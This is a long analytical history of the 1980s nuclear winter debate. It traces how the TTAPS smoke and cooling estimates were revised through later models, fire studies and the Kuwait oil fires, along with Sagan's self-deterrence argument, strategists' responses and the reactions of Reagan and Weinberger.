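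Levi and Rothman traced the thick smoke to assumptions that TTAPS had made for this case alone. TTAPS had doubled both the density of fuel in city centres and the share of each city that counted as its centre. It had also more than doubled its figure for how much smoke each tonne of fuel left in the air after rain. With the baseline's numbers, the attack would have produced about a tenth as much smoke. Levi and Rothman also estimated that the burned area equalled a tenth of the built-up land in about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. The war would therefore have been large, despite its small total yield of 100 megatons.

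### The first checks, in Livermore and Moscow

The study by Tarter and colleagues was an internal report of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It is dated 15 August 1983, four months before TTAPS was published, but the Livermore scientists had an early version of the TTAPS calculations. They assumed a war of about 5,300 megatons and 6,300 warheads, aimed at military bases, industry and important cities.

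They doubted several of the TTAPS inputs. Igniting a city might take 50 percent more heat than TTAPS assumed, cities might hold only half as much fuel, and that fuel might give off as little as a tenth of the smoke. They thought firestorms were unlikely to carry smoke into the stratosphere. They also thought TTAPS might have understated the effect, for example if more of the fuel burned or rain removed less of the smoke. Their own reference case was 208 teragrams of smoke, 150 from cities and 58 from forests. They warned that the figure for cities could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

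Livermore's climate model had two dimensions, latitude and height, so smoke could spread north and south. In its simulations, average land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell by 5 to 10°C within 10 to 15 days, and the scientists thought the middle of a continent might cool by as much as 30°C. Visible light at the surface fell by 90 per cent or more. Recovery took one to six months or longer, depending on how fast rain cleared the smoke from the air.

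The Livermore team also found that smoke close to the ground does much less harm. Low smoke warms the air near the surface, and that air radiates heat down to the ground. Once the smoke rises, it loses more of its heat to space and the surface cools. The height of the smoke affects both how long it lasts and how much it cools the surface.

The conclusion that Sagan and his colleagues reached is somewhat more credible because Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no obvious wish to agree, reached broadly the same one. But this was only a partial check, because Livermore started from a similar war and the same few measurements of smoke. Its models also moved the smoke with the winds and rain of an undisturbed atmosphere, an assumption that the report calls "clearly not valid", though no one yet had the tools to do better.

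Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow, made the first three-dimensional calculation in 1983. They used a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and works out how air, heat and moisture move between them. It could represent continents, oceans and winds that changed in response to the smoke, none of which TTAPS had. But the boxes were coarse, 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, and the model had only two atmospheric layers. It also held the smoke in a fixed region, so the altered winds could not carry it away.

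The Soviet result supported the last step in the argument, that blocked sunlight would cool the continents, and added that the heated smoke would disturb winds across the globe. According to the CIA, the Soviet work relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. It also started from early smoke estimates that the CIA considered grossly exaggerated, which helps to explain why Soviet scientists consistently reported worse cooling than most Western ones. The CIA was judging a rival's propaganda as well as its science, but the Soviet work did depend on American inputs, so it could not independently confirm how much smoke there would be.

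### How much would burn

Over the next two years, most of the argument was about fires. In December 1984 the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published a study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. Its committee started from the TTAPS analysis but halved the area of burning forest to 250,000 square kilometres. It estimated 180 teragrams of smoke, close to the TTAPS figure, with a range of 20 to 650 teragrams.

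By the same arithmetic, the low end of that range, 20 teragrams, would let about three quarters of the sunlight through, and the high end, 650, would let through almost none. The committee concluded that a major war could disturb the atmosphere dramatically for at least several weeks, but that it could not say with any precision how severe the disturbance would be.

The estimate of smoke from wildfires was the first to be reduced. TTAPS had assumed that half a million square kilometres would burn. R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, of the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation, examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities one at a time, taking into account the vegetation and the average weather of each month. According to Weinberger (1985), in his report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, their estimate of wildfire smoke was lower than that of TTAPS by a factor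 of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. Damp or snow-covered land does not burn well, and many missile silos stand among fields and grass.

Small and Bush's large correction to the forest row of the table removed a third of the smoke and left the theory dependent on what happened to cities. Even if forests contributed no smoke, the cities in the TTAPS baseline would still produce about 130 teragrams of it, with an absorption optical depth of 1. About 18 per cent of the sunlight would then reach the ground, instead of 5 per cent.

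The uncertainty about cities came as much from the war plans as from the physics. Levi and Rothman considered the TTAPS figure of 240,000 square kilometres of burning city a very improbable upper limit. To reach it, a thousand megatons would have to fall evenly on virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. Real attacks would burn less area because strikes would overlap; planners may aim 60 warheads at Moscow alone. When Levi and Rothman combined the uncertainties in area, fuel, smoke and rain, they got a range of 4 to 318 teragrams.

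SCOPE reached a similar view in its 1985 study, which used the example of a war of 6,000 megatons and more than 12,000 warheads. Its scientists judged that the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres affected the outcome more than any other assumption about the war, which made total megatonnage, the number most people argued about, a poor guide to the danger.

### Winds, oceans and seasons

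While fire researchers were revising the smoke estimates, climate modellers were replacing models of a single column of air with three-dimensional ones. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, used one at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. They kept smoke with an absorption optical depth of 3 over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks. Oceans moderated the average cooling, as TTAPS had expected, but temperatures in continental interiors could still drop well below freezing within days in any season.

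That experiment tested only whether darkness would lead to cold. It used a layer of smoke about twice as thick as in the TTAPS baseline, and the smoke could not move or wash out. Covey and his colleagues saw, however, that the heated air would change the winds in ways that might spread smoke well beyond the latitudes where it started.

The next models simulated the smoke's movement and showed two opposing effects. Weinberger summarised early results in which rain removed a substantial part of the smoke at low altitudes while it was still spreading. But sunlight also heats black smoke, and the heated air rises and carries the smoke with it. Levi and Rothman described a July simulation in which the modellers released 170 teragrams of smoke between two and five kilometres up and compared it with the same amount of an imaginary substance that absorbed no light. After 20 days, ten times as much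 of the smoke remained as of the imaginary substance, because the smoke had risen above the rain.

The season of the war also proved important. TTAPS had used sunlight averaged over the whole year, so it could not distinguish a war in July from one in January. The northern continents receive little sunlight in winter, so blocking it cools them by only several degrees. Smoke in summer blocks much more of the sun's heat, and it rises faster because the sun is stronger.

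Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two of the three scientists behind the 1984 experiment, published the best-known milder result in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1986. Their model included oceans, moving smoke and rain, and they found that summer temperatures would fall to levels more like autumn than deep winter. People soon began calling this "nuclear autumn". They also started the smoke lower than other studies did, with half of it below 2.8 kilometres, compared with 6.5 kilometres in the highest of the other profiles.

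The smoke's starting height affects how much of it rain removes early. Turco and colleagues later reported that 25 to 40 per cent of the smoke from the low profile would escape early removal, compared with up to 60 per cent from a higher one. They preferred a midpoint of four to six kilometres, based on newer simulations of city fires. Thompson and Schneider had made the models more realistic, but they chose a starting height that now looks somewhat favourable to a mild result. Their work made human extinction from cold look very unlikely, but the cooling they calculated was still large for a growing season.

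Wildfires provided some evidence, independent of the models, that smoke cools the ground. In September 1987, wildfire smoke lay over the Klamath River valley in northern California and southern Oregon for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal. In May of the same year, smoke from forest fires in China had lowered daytime temperatures in Alaska by 2 to 6°C. Night temperatures hardly changed in either case. These episodes confirm that smoke can cool the ground quickly, though forest smoke is paler than city smoke and in neither case did it cover a hemisphere.

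### The 1990 reassessment

By 1990, Turco and the other four TTAPS scientists had several years of new measurements, and when they rechecked their estimates they found large errors. They had overestimated the world's stock of flammable material by a factor of two to three, mostly by counting too much timber, and underestimated the soot produced per tonne of fuel by a factor of about five. They had also assumed that rain would immediately remove roughly twice as much soot as the new evidence supported.

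The soot estimate rose because researchers burned larger and more realistic test fires. A small stack of wood burning with plenty of air turns at most 0.4 per cent of its mass into soot. Stacks of about 100 kilograms with a restricted air supply produced up to 3 per cent, and fires in the rooms of a concrete building may be more like these. Turco and colleagues settled on 1 per cent for wood, 6 per cent for petroleum, 8 per cent for plastics and 10 per cent for asphalt roofing. Oil and plastic account for much of the soot from a burning city even though they are a small part of its contents.

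Rain removed less soot than expected because fresh soot repels water. Cloud droplets form around particles, and in one set of experiments 25 to 75 per cent of wood-smoke particles could seed droplets, but only about 1 per cent of soot particles from kerosene could. A fire also fills its cloud with other particles that compete for the available water, producing many tiny droplets that do not easily merge into rain. Turco and colleagues therefore lowered their estimate of the share of soot that rain removes immediately from 25–50 per cent to 10–25 per cent.

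With the new numbers, the fires produced 105 teragrams of soot. If rain removes a fifth of it and the rest spreads over the hemisphere, absorbing light at 7 square metres per gram, the absorption optical depth is 2.3, compared with about 1.4 in the earlier studies. The corrections had largely cancelled out. Turco and colleagues thought this reaffirmed the theory, and wrote that the predicted effects had changed by no more than a factor of two.

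That assessment is generous. The first answer held up partly by luck, because its errors happened to offset each other, and the assessors had a stake in the result. Their range for the optical depth ran from 0.24, which would let through about two thirds of the sunlight, to 10.4, which would make it dark at noon. They considered the middle of the range most likely, but no experiment could settle how a whole city would burn, and no scientist could say which cities an enemy would attack.

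The temperatures were steadier than the smoke. Turco and colleagues reported three-dimensional simulations of a July war at three levels of smoke, and gave the average cooling over land between 30 and 70 degrees north:

| Absorption optical depth | Average cooling over land |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 5°C |
| 1 | about 13°C |
| 3 | about 22°C |

Ten times the smoke gives only about four times the cooling. The first layer of smoke blocks much of the light, so each further layer has less left to block. The forecast therefore changes fairly little if the optical depth is 3 rather than 2, but a great deal if it is 0.5 rather than 0.1. To refute the theory, critics needed to show that cities would not burn on this scale at all or that the smoke would stay low, not just that the smoke would be a little thinner.

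Turco and colleagues estimated that a full-scale summer war would cool the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C, with local drops of up to 35°C. Their 1983 estimate, corrected for the effect of the oceans, had been 10 to 25°C. Models developed since then had lowered the first estimate of cooling over land by a few degrees, and predicted midsummer freezing in only some regions rather than months of unbroken frost.

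### The Kuwait oil fires

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to about 700 oil wells in Kuwait, which burned for some eight months. Members of the TTAPS group had warned that the smoke could affect the climate far beyond the region. According to Skeptoid, a podcast on disputed scientific claims, the fires released about a million tons of smoke and temperatures fell around the Persian Gulf, but the wider effects did not occur. Sagan later discussed the mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

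The forecast was wrong about how high the smoke would rise. Hundreds of separate wells burned across a wide area, and no single plume was hot enough to carry smoke into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight did not lift it there afterwards either. The smoke stayed low, where it soon washed out or dispersed.

The Kuwait oil fires were too weak a test to refute nuclear winter, although critics often treat them as a refutation. The million tons the wells released over months is about one teragram, less than a two-hundredth of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline. A year earlier, Turco and colleagues had written that about ten teragrams of pure soot would be needed to significantly affect the global balance of sunlight and heat. By that standard, the smoke from Kuwait was too little to cause a worldwide winter even if all of it had risen high into the atmosphere. The heat from the wells was also less concentrated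 than the heat from a burning city would be.

The Kuwait oil fires were the largest real fires to which anyone had applied these ideas, and their smoke did not rise as predicted. Petroleum supplied about a third of the soot in the 1990 estimate, and Turco and colleagues had argued that attacks on refineries alone, using only a few megatons, might darken the hemisphere. Besides damaging Sagan's reputation, the Kuwait fires made that claim harder to accept without better evidence that many scattered oil fires can lift their own smoke.

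### Why a milder winter could still starve people

The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia lowered the northern hemisphere's average temperature by perhaps less than 1°C the following year. Snow fell in New England in June, and people remembered 1816 as the year without a summer. By comparison, the small-smoke case in the 1990 simulations cooled northern land by about 5°C in July.

These averages don't show single nights of frost, which can kill a crop that has survived a cool month. Such frosts become much more likely when the average drops by several degrees. A war in spring would cool the land slightly less than one in July, but it would be more likely to bring killing frosts because the ground would already be colder and the plants would be young. A winter war would do less immediate damage, but in the simulations the smoke that rose too high for rain to wash out lasted for about a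 year, long enough to affect the next harvest.

The simulations that Turco and colleagues described also showed large losses of the rain and sunlight that crops need. July rainfall over land between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 75 per cent, whether the smoke was thin or thick. Livermore's simpler model had given a reduction of only 20 to 30 per cent in 1983. The newer models allowed the smoke to warm the upper air and cool the ground, which stops moist air from rising and forming rain. Sunlight over the same latitudes fell by about 40 per cent with thin smoke and 90 per cent with thick smoke.

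Once the smoke cleared, more ultraviolet light might reach the plants. Preliminary calculations suggested that the hot, rising smoke would push the ozone layer towards the southern hemisphere while nitrogen oxides from the fireballs destroyed part of the rest. In these calculations, the northern hemisphere lost 40 to 50 per cent of its ozone after 20 days, and harmful ultraviolet radiation could stay at two to three times its normal level for a year or longer after the skies cleared.

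The change from "winter" to "autumn" mattered less for farming than for climate modelling. Turco and colleagues expected that even the smaller amounts of smoke could cause massive crop losses in temperate and tropical regions, and that hunger and other after-effects might kill more people worldwide than the explosions. Most of the simulations also forecast that the summer monsoon would fail in Asia, where hundreds of millions of people depended on it for food, many of them in countries that would have no part in the war.

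## The argument that a nuclear attack would defeat itself, 1983 to 1987

Carl Sagan drew policy conclusions before other scientists had finished checking the climate results. His Foreign Affairs article came out in the winter of 1983, at about the same time as TTAPS, and argued that a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even if nobody retaliated. Over the next four years, strategists took up the claim, including some at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American military. Several asked what a government that believed the claim would do, without assessing the physics.

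### Sagan's case

Sagan thought that smoke would have only minor effects below a threshold of about 100 million tonnes, released more or less at once, and that the damage would grow quickly above it. A few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to reach it. An attack on missile silos, which raises dust and starts fewer fires, might take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level. Sagan put the overall figure "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads, assuming the mix of yields that the superpowers then had. Together they owned about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands. By his count, the United States arsenal had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet arsenal around 1966, without any leader knowing it.

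Sagan then counted the warheads that a first strike would need. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had dozens of bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. An attacker would need two or three warheads per target to be fairly sure of destroying it, or 2,200 to 4,500 in total. Sagan concluded that a major first strike would be near the threshold and perhaps well over it. Most of these warheads would fall on silos, where the threshold is highest, so the count is less decisive than it looks. His conclusion relied on fires at the other targets, many of them close to cities or forests.

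Sagan said that winds would carry the smoke away from the attacked country and bring nuclear winter to the attacker after about ten days. He called such a strike national suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate". In this case H, the harm that an attacker's own weapons do to it, exceeds the gain. The danger could deter only people who knew about it, so Sagan hoped that publicity around the research would make a first strike less likely.

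Alan Weiner argued in *Really Cold War*, a February 1984 column for Harvard's student newspaper, that if a nuclear attack would also harm the attacker, neither country needed a huge arsenal that could survive a first strike and hit back. Sagan, however, wanted each side to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not destroy, though a much smaller one.

Sagan had a different reason for cutting arsenals. A leader who understands nuclear winter may decide against a first strike, but this does not prevent a computer fault, an unauthorised launch or "madness in high office". Any of these might set off the catastrophe, but only while the world's arsenals stayed above the threshold. Sagan therefore called for a reduction of more than 90 per cent. He thought the remaining weapons would still deter an attack, because a thousand or so warheads was about the number the superpowers had publicly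 described as sufficient in the 1950s and 1960s.

A 90 per cent cut would have left about 1,800 strategic warheads, near the top of Sagan's range for the threshold. He also wrote that a prudent policy would assume a threshold below the bottom of that range. Such a policy would leave fewer than 500 warheads worldwide, a cut of more than 97 per cent.

The two halves of the argument also conflict. Once arsenals fall below the threshold, the smoke from a first strike would no longer ruin the attacker, so fear of nuclear winter would no longer protect anyone. Sagan saw part of this problem, noting that as the numbers fell, one side might become able to destroy nearly all the other's silos without causing a winter. He proposed secure retaliatory forces as the solution, and suggested that each side might even gain by helping the other build one. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat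 of retaliation again.

### The arithmetic of an unproven risk

Nobody knew where the threshold lay, so an attacker would have had to weigh a chance of winter rather than a certainty. An attack pays only if

G > p(n) × L

where G is the attacker's gain, p(n) is the chance that n warheads cause a severe winter, and L is what that winter would cost the attacker. (Here p is the chance of a winter, whereas earlier it stood for the chance of retaliation.) The right-hand side is H, weighted by how likely it is. The inequality leaves out retaliation, because Sagan's claim was that an attack could fail without any.

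As an illustration, suppose the attacker gains G = 100 from the attack but loses L = 10,000 if it causes a nuclear winter. A 1 per cent chance of winter then means an expected loss of 100, which cancels the gain. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 500, five times the gain. The attack can therefore leave the attacker worse off on average even if it would probably not cause a winter.

With these numbers, the bottom of Sagan's range matters far more than the top. Suppose a planner thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Each warhead beyond 500 then adds one fifteenth of a percentage point to the risk, which reaches 1 per cent at 515. A sceptic who gives Sagan one chance in 20 of being right still faces a 5 per cent risk from a strike with 2,200 warheads, and should not launch it. Someone who gives him one chance in 200 faces an average loss of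 50, which is less than the gain from the strike.

If a planner treats an unproven risk as zero, the right-hand side is zero however large L is, and every attack that looked worthwhile before still does. American planners were in effect doing this in 1985, according to a study by the consulting firm Palomar for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. Palomar found that detailed attack plans took no account of how much smoke and dust a given target or warhead would produce, as the Los Angeles Times reported that year in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Planners had long ignored fire damage in the same way.

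Palomar's analysts also doubted that a government would give full weight to a delayed loss. In the Nautilus Institute's *Implications of the “Nuclear Winter” Thesis*, they expected the United States to keep trying to limit the immediate destruction of its own territory "even if a nuclear winter could eventually engulf the entire Northern Hemisphere".

L covers only the attacker's own loss. Sagan pointed out that India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia might collapse even if no bombs fell on them. He also estimated that human extinction would prevent the lives of about 500 trillion future people, making it about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. These were his strongest moral reasons for disarmament, but they restrain an attacker only if the attacker cares about foreigners and future generations.

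### Fewer weapons or cleaner ones

Sagan wanted governments to reduce p(n) by reducing n, but they could also reduce it by making each warhead start fewer fires. Suppose that a strike with 2,200 ordinary warheads carries a 5 per cent risk of winter, and that using the same number of small, accurate warheads would lower the risk to 0.1 per cent. The average loss falls from 500 to 10, and the gain from attacking now exceeds it. Cutting the strike to 500 warheads would also avoid the winter, but most of the targets would survive and the attacker would gain little. A government that still wants to be able to fight a nuclear war will therefore prefer switching to weapons that start fewer fires over reducing the number of weapons.

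Sagan had foreseen this response. He thought intercontinental missiles might soon land within 35 metres of their targets. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres down before exploding would dig a crater about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a hardened silo. Several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. He called these warheads "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon" and feared building them would look like preparation for a first strike. He also expected a long and dangerous transition, when there would be enough new weapons to tempt an attacker while enough old ones remained to cause a nuclear winter.

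He was equally doubtful of a treaty under which both sides would stop aiming at cities, because a missile's owner could change its target coordinates back an hour after inspectors had checked them. He did not think missile defences would solve the problem either. Optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking warheads to get through, and even 5 per cent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is within his range.

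Philip Romero's RAND paper *Nuclear winter: implications for U.S. and Soviet nuclear strategy* (1984) described much the same future with less alarm. He took no position on whether TTAPS was correct. If leaders believed it, he expected them to stop assigning their reserve forces to attack cities and to make each phase of a campaign much smaller, so that a war would last longer. Later, low-yield warheads that penetrated the earth might let them fight without causing a nuclear winter. Romero thought most of these changes would follow from technical trends that were older than TTAPS, though concern about nuclear winter might speed them up.

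Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had advised Washington for 35 years, favoured the change. The 1985 Los Angeles Times column *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic* set out the argument he had just made in Foreign Affairs. Wohlstetter accepted that enough warheads on enough flammable targets might freeze the world, but he thought some studies were based on extravagant wars. One included superpower attacks on Jakarta, Bombay and New Delhi, where neither superpower had forces. He argued that Soviet leaders who took the danger seriously could avoid it by attacking airfields or troops with small, accurate weapons. They would be tempted to try if an American president could respond only by surrendering or by burning Soviet cities. Wohlstetter wanted the president to have precise non-nuclear bombs and small nuclear warheads instead, partly because he found the threat to exterminate civilians morally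 repugnant.

The physicist Freeman Dyson feared a race to make nuclear war "safe" again. He predicted that planners would change their targets and build only warheads of less than 100 kilotons. The change of targets would matter more, because the smallest war in the TTAPS study used 100-kiloton warheads, all of them on city centres.

Altfeld and Cimbala (1985) brought the subject of targets to military readers in *Targeting for Nuclear Winter*, an article in Parameters, the journal of the U.S. Army War College. They called it "a speculative essay". Proposals in these years for smaller warheads and different targets had little visible effect. Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a review of the debate, noted that the Pentagon had not adopted them. The Pentagon still wanted large weapons such as the ten-warhead MX missile, and still planned to attack cities.

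Cleaner weapons remain a strong reply wherever the threshold lies, because they produce less smoke however many are used, but an attack with them could still escalate. Suppose a clean attack has a one in ten chance of growing into a general war against cities, and such a war has an even chance of causing a nuclear winter. The risk is then back to 5 per cent, and the new warheads have barely reduced the attacker's risk. Some of that smoke would come from the enemy's weapons, so the harm would no longer be purely self-inflicted. Wohlstetter thought that a nuclear war might stay limited, as both sides saw their destruction approaching or ran out of sensible military goals. The SCOPE study cited him alongside strategists who thought that almost any use could escalate into global war, and concluded that the argument "cannot be settled".

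### What fear of winter does to threats

Gertler (1985), in *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, asked what would happen to America's alliances if people came to believe the theory. The paper is good evidence only of Gertler's own views, because RAND issued it in a series of less formal papers that staff usually wrote in their own time. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, quote it at length and treat it as a sign of disagreement inside the defence establishment, which probably reads too much into it.

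Gertler found it "disturbing" that some commentators saw no serious consequences for policy. If the smoke from a nuclear war in Europe would drift over America, Europeans had a new reason to doubt the American promise to defend them, and Gertler foresaw an "unprecedented crisis of confidence" in NATO. The Soviet Union, with its larger conventional forces, might gamble that American leaders would be too afraid of the effects on the climate to use nuclear weapons against an invasion.

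He also suggested that Britain or France alone could cause a nuclear winter, which might make the American guarantee seem unnecessary and encourage calls on both sides of the Atlantic to end it. This holds only if a few hundred warheads are enough to cause a winter, since neither country had more than that. It also assumes that people who had stopped believing an American threat to start a winter would believe a British or French one. They might, because a country defending its own territory has more to lose by holding back.

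Gertler and Weiner disagreed about battlefield weapons. Gertler thought that "tactical" weapons would no longer be a separate class, because any nuclear weapon might start a nuclear winter. Weiner thought they would become the only usable kind. He argued that NATO could credibly threaten to fire them at an invading army, because neither side would dare to escalate towards the threshold for a nuclear winter.

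Both men overstated their case. A nuclear shell fired at a tank column could not produce 100 million tonnes of smoke, so Gertler's argument holds only if the war escalates. Weiner's holds only if commanders know where the threshold is and stop before crossing it. Scouras and colleagues add that Weiner's reasoning is dangerous, because if both sides expect fear of nuclear winter to keep a small nuclear war small, they may be less afraid to start one.

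Gertler's broader objection was that an attacker would expect less retaliation from a victim known to fear the smoke. He therefore wanted Washington to persuade Soviet leaders to take the danger seriously too.

His more practical advice was that American forces should avoid striking cities and forests, and rely more on accurate low-yield and non-nuclear weapons. He added that they might also need more neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. He also wanted the president to know the "boomerang effect", meaning the likely consequences of every detonation for the United States, before giving any order. Nobody could have supplied that information in 1985, when forecasts for a major war still ranged from a few weeks of dim light to almost total darkness.

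Other writers thought that nuclear winter would strengthen deterrence by making war even more terrible, a view close to the Pentagon's official one. Some replied that nuclear war was already so dreadful that the threat of a winter would add nothing to deterrence. Scouras and colleagues find this reply illogical, since it matters whether hundreds of millions of people die or billions. They concede, though, that the reply would be correct if planners believed it, because deterrence depends on what planners believe.

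Whether fear of winter strengthens or weakens deterrence depends mainly on the size of the attack. After a strike with thousands of warheads, smoke is already rising and retaliation would make the victim's own winter only somewhat worse, so the victim has little climatic reason to hold back. The attacker must therefore fear both the smoke and the retaliation. After a conventional invasion or a strike with a few dozen warheads, no winter has begun, and the victim could lose everything by retaliating on a large scale. Fear of winter therefore helps to deter massive attacks, while Gertler's objection applies to small and conventional ones. Neither side needs to know the exact threshold, as long as both think that a massive attack might cause a winter and a small one would not.

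### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker might try to exploit this difference by firing as many warheads as possible without causing a winter, leaving the victim to decide whether to cause one. Sagan thought this would fail. The United States and the Soviet Union each had too many essential targets for such an attack to destroy, so the victim would keep much of its force. It might retaliate at once against a few cities, or wait some months for the smoke to clear and then retaliate massively. He was less sure about Britain, France and China, because an attacker might destroy all of their few fixed bases without causing a winter, although British and French missile submarines would survive.

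Palomar's analysts also thought that nuclear winter might reduce the incentive for a first strike against missile silos but could make a "decapitating attack" on the enemy's leaders and command centres more attractive. Such an attack would need fewer warheads, because there are far fewer command centres than silos. Sagan had pointed out that local commanders, cut off from their leaders, could go on fighting for weeks and burn more cities. An attack kept small to limit smoke might therefore still lead to a great deal of it.

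Uncertainty about the threshold weakens all these schemes. An attacker who hopes to stay just below the threshold has to know where it is, and in the illustrative case above, 15 warheads too many eliminated the whole gain. Because the smoke estimates varied so widely, a cautious attacker would have to stay so far below the threshold that the strike could achieve little.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how far arsenals should fall. Sagan's low threshold rested largely on the TTAPS attack on city centres. Levi and Rothman estimated that this attack might have produced only about 13 million tonnes of smoke, far less than the 100 million Sagan thought necessary for a nuclear winter. A threshold lower than his would have meant demanding deeper cuts. According to Rueter and Kalil, Sagan and Turco later wrote that if each side could cause a nuclear winter with about a hundred weapons,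 the world should move quickly towards abolition.

A much higher threshold would make nuclear winter nearly irrelevant to planners. Palomar's analysts observed that if only a general nuclear war could cause it, the war would already have destroyed so much that the later cold would be "of relatively little consequence for planning purposes". In the inequality, L counts only losses the attacker does not already expect, so it is small for an attacker who expects total ruin from retaliation. The self-deterrence argument is therefore strongest for attacks large enough to cause a winter but successful enough that the attacker escapes most retaliation. A planner would imagine a good first strike in this way.

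Romero warned in 1984 that further research would probably both confirm and contradict TTAPS without necessarily resolving the issue, and that politics might interfere with sober analysis. Rueter and Kalil later found that politics largely had interfered. Hawks used the findings to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence, while doves used them to argue for arms control, disarmament or a deterrent based on mutual destruction. Only a smaller group of analysts, whom Rueter and Kalil called the "pragmatic Center", treated the problem more flexibly.

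## How American and NATO officials responded, 1983 to 1988

The nuclear winter theory surprised the Pentagon's own specialists, who had never considered what smoke might do to the climate, according to Burr (2024) in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, a National Security Archive collection of official records. Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the Defense Department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined at not realizing" it. Over the next five years officials paid for research and wrote several reports, but the theory did not lead them to change war plans or weapons purchases.

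### First reactions

The Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, was at first reluctant to support a broad research effort but had changed its mind by February 1984. In a briefing that month, its staff saw "serious potential for severe consequences" from a large nuclear war, along with "very large uncertainties", and on one chart they labelled the cooling "atmospheric trauma". Other agencies were less supportive. Two of the TTAPS scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, worked for NASA and faced some pressure there not to present their findings.

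On 14 February, the same month, President Reagan met Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, who mentioned nuclear winter while warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the official record of the meeting, Reagan acknowledged that nuclear winter was "theoretically possible".

Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was the theory's most prominent critic among weapons scientists. He was also promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Burr writes that Teller had never thought of a large climatic effect and looked for ways to refute or weaken the idea. Livermore staff helped him with a critical article that he published in Nature in 1984, but he conceded that the "possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded". He could hardly have ruled it out, since Livermore's own scientists,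 including his former doctoral student Michael MacCracken, had calculated a large cooling the year before.

### Reagan's interview of February 1985

On 11 February 1985, a year after meeting Kinnock, Reagan raised nuclear winter himself in an Oval Office interview with four reporters from The New York Times. Burr calls the occasion a press conference, but the newspaper's *Transcript of Reagan Interview on a Range of Foreign Issues* (1985) names the four reporters. They had asked whether missile defences would protect whole cities or only missile sites.

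According to the official transcript from the Reagan Library (1985), President Reagan said many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no winner, because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled the eruptions of the 1800s that had brought snow in July and a year without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do "if one volcano can do that". He then said that "the nuclear winter that scientists have been talking about" was possible.

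Reagan meant this as an argument for missile defence. He immediately added that defences should keep missiles from reaching their targets, whatever those were. Earlier in the interview he had compared such defences to gas masks, which armies kept after the 1925 ban on poison gas. He wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but he would continue missile defence research even if the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts, because somebody might cheat. Reagan and Teller therefore backed the same programme but treated the nuclear winter theory in opposite ways. Neither needed to settle whether the theory was true, since missile defence had other justifications.

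### Weinberger's report to Congress

By then, Congress had ordered the secretary of defence to report on nuclear winter by 1 March 1985. Section 1107 of the Defense Department's authorisation act for 1985 required him to review the science and provide "a thorough evaluation" of what it meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, procurement and deployment, as well as for arms control and civil defence. He also had to explain how the government would act on the results. The law allowed classified additions, so the report could discuss targets despite secrecy rules.

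In his 17-page reply, Weinberger accepted the basic mechanism, writing that scientists broadly agreed on how a major attack could start fires whose smoke would block sunlight. He wrote that some cooling might occur over at least the northern mid-latitudes, but considered its size and duration "beyond our ability to predict, even in gross terms". He also thought no one could say whether the cooling would matter much compared with the blast and radioactivity. He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel that thought the evidence ruled out neither months of frost nor an outcome with no lasting effects.

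This was a fair description of the science in early 1985. Weinberger's critics could have used his concession that even the milder climatic effects might threaten human survival on a scale similar to the other horrors of nuclear war. He nonetheless concluded that deterrence, arms control and missile defence remained "fundamentally sound", and that the new findings only strengthened the case for preventing war. Most of the remaining pages presented existing government policies as ways of reducing the danger.

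| Existing policy | How Weinberger linked it to the climate |
|---|---|
| More accurate, smaller weapons | In about 20 years the American stockpile had lost some 30 per cent of its warheads and nearly three quarters of its total yield |
| Modernisation of nuclear forces | Command systems that survive an attack reduce the pressure to fire early, and new weapons replace older ones, such as the Titan missile, that might do more harm |
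| Limited strike options | A president could respond without encouraging escalation, and planners might later adjust the options to limit climatic effects |
| Arms reduction talks | Washington had proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Defences would destroy warheads before they reached their targets |

Weinberger acknowledged that these policies began before anyone was investigating the climatic effects, so they cannot count as responses to the research. Some might still have reduced the smoke from a war, but he did not estimate how much smoke any of them would prevent.

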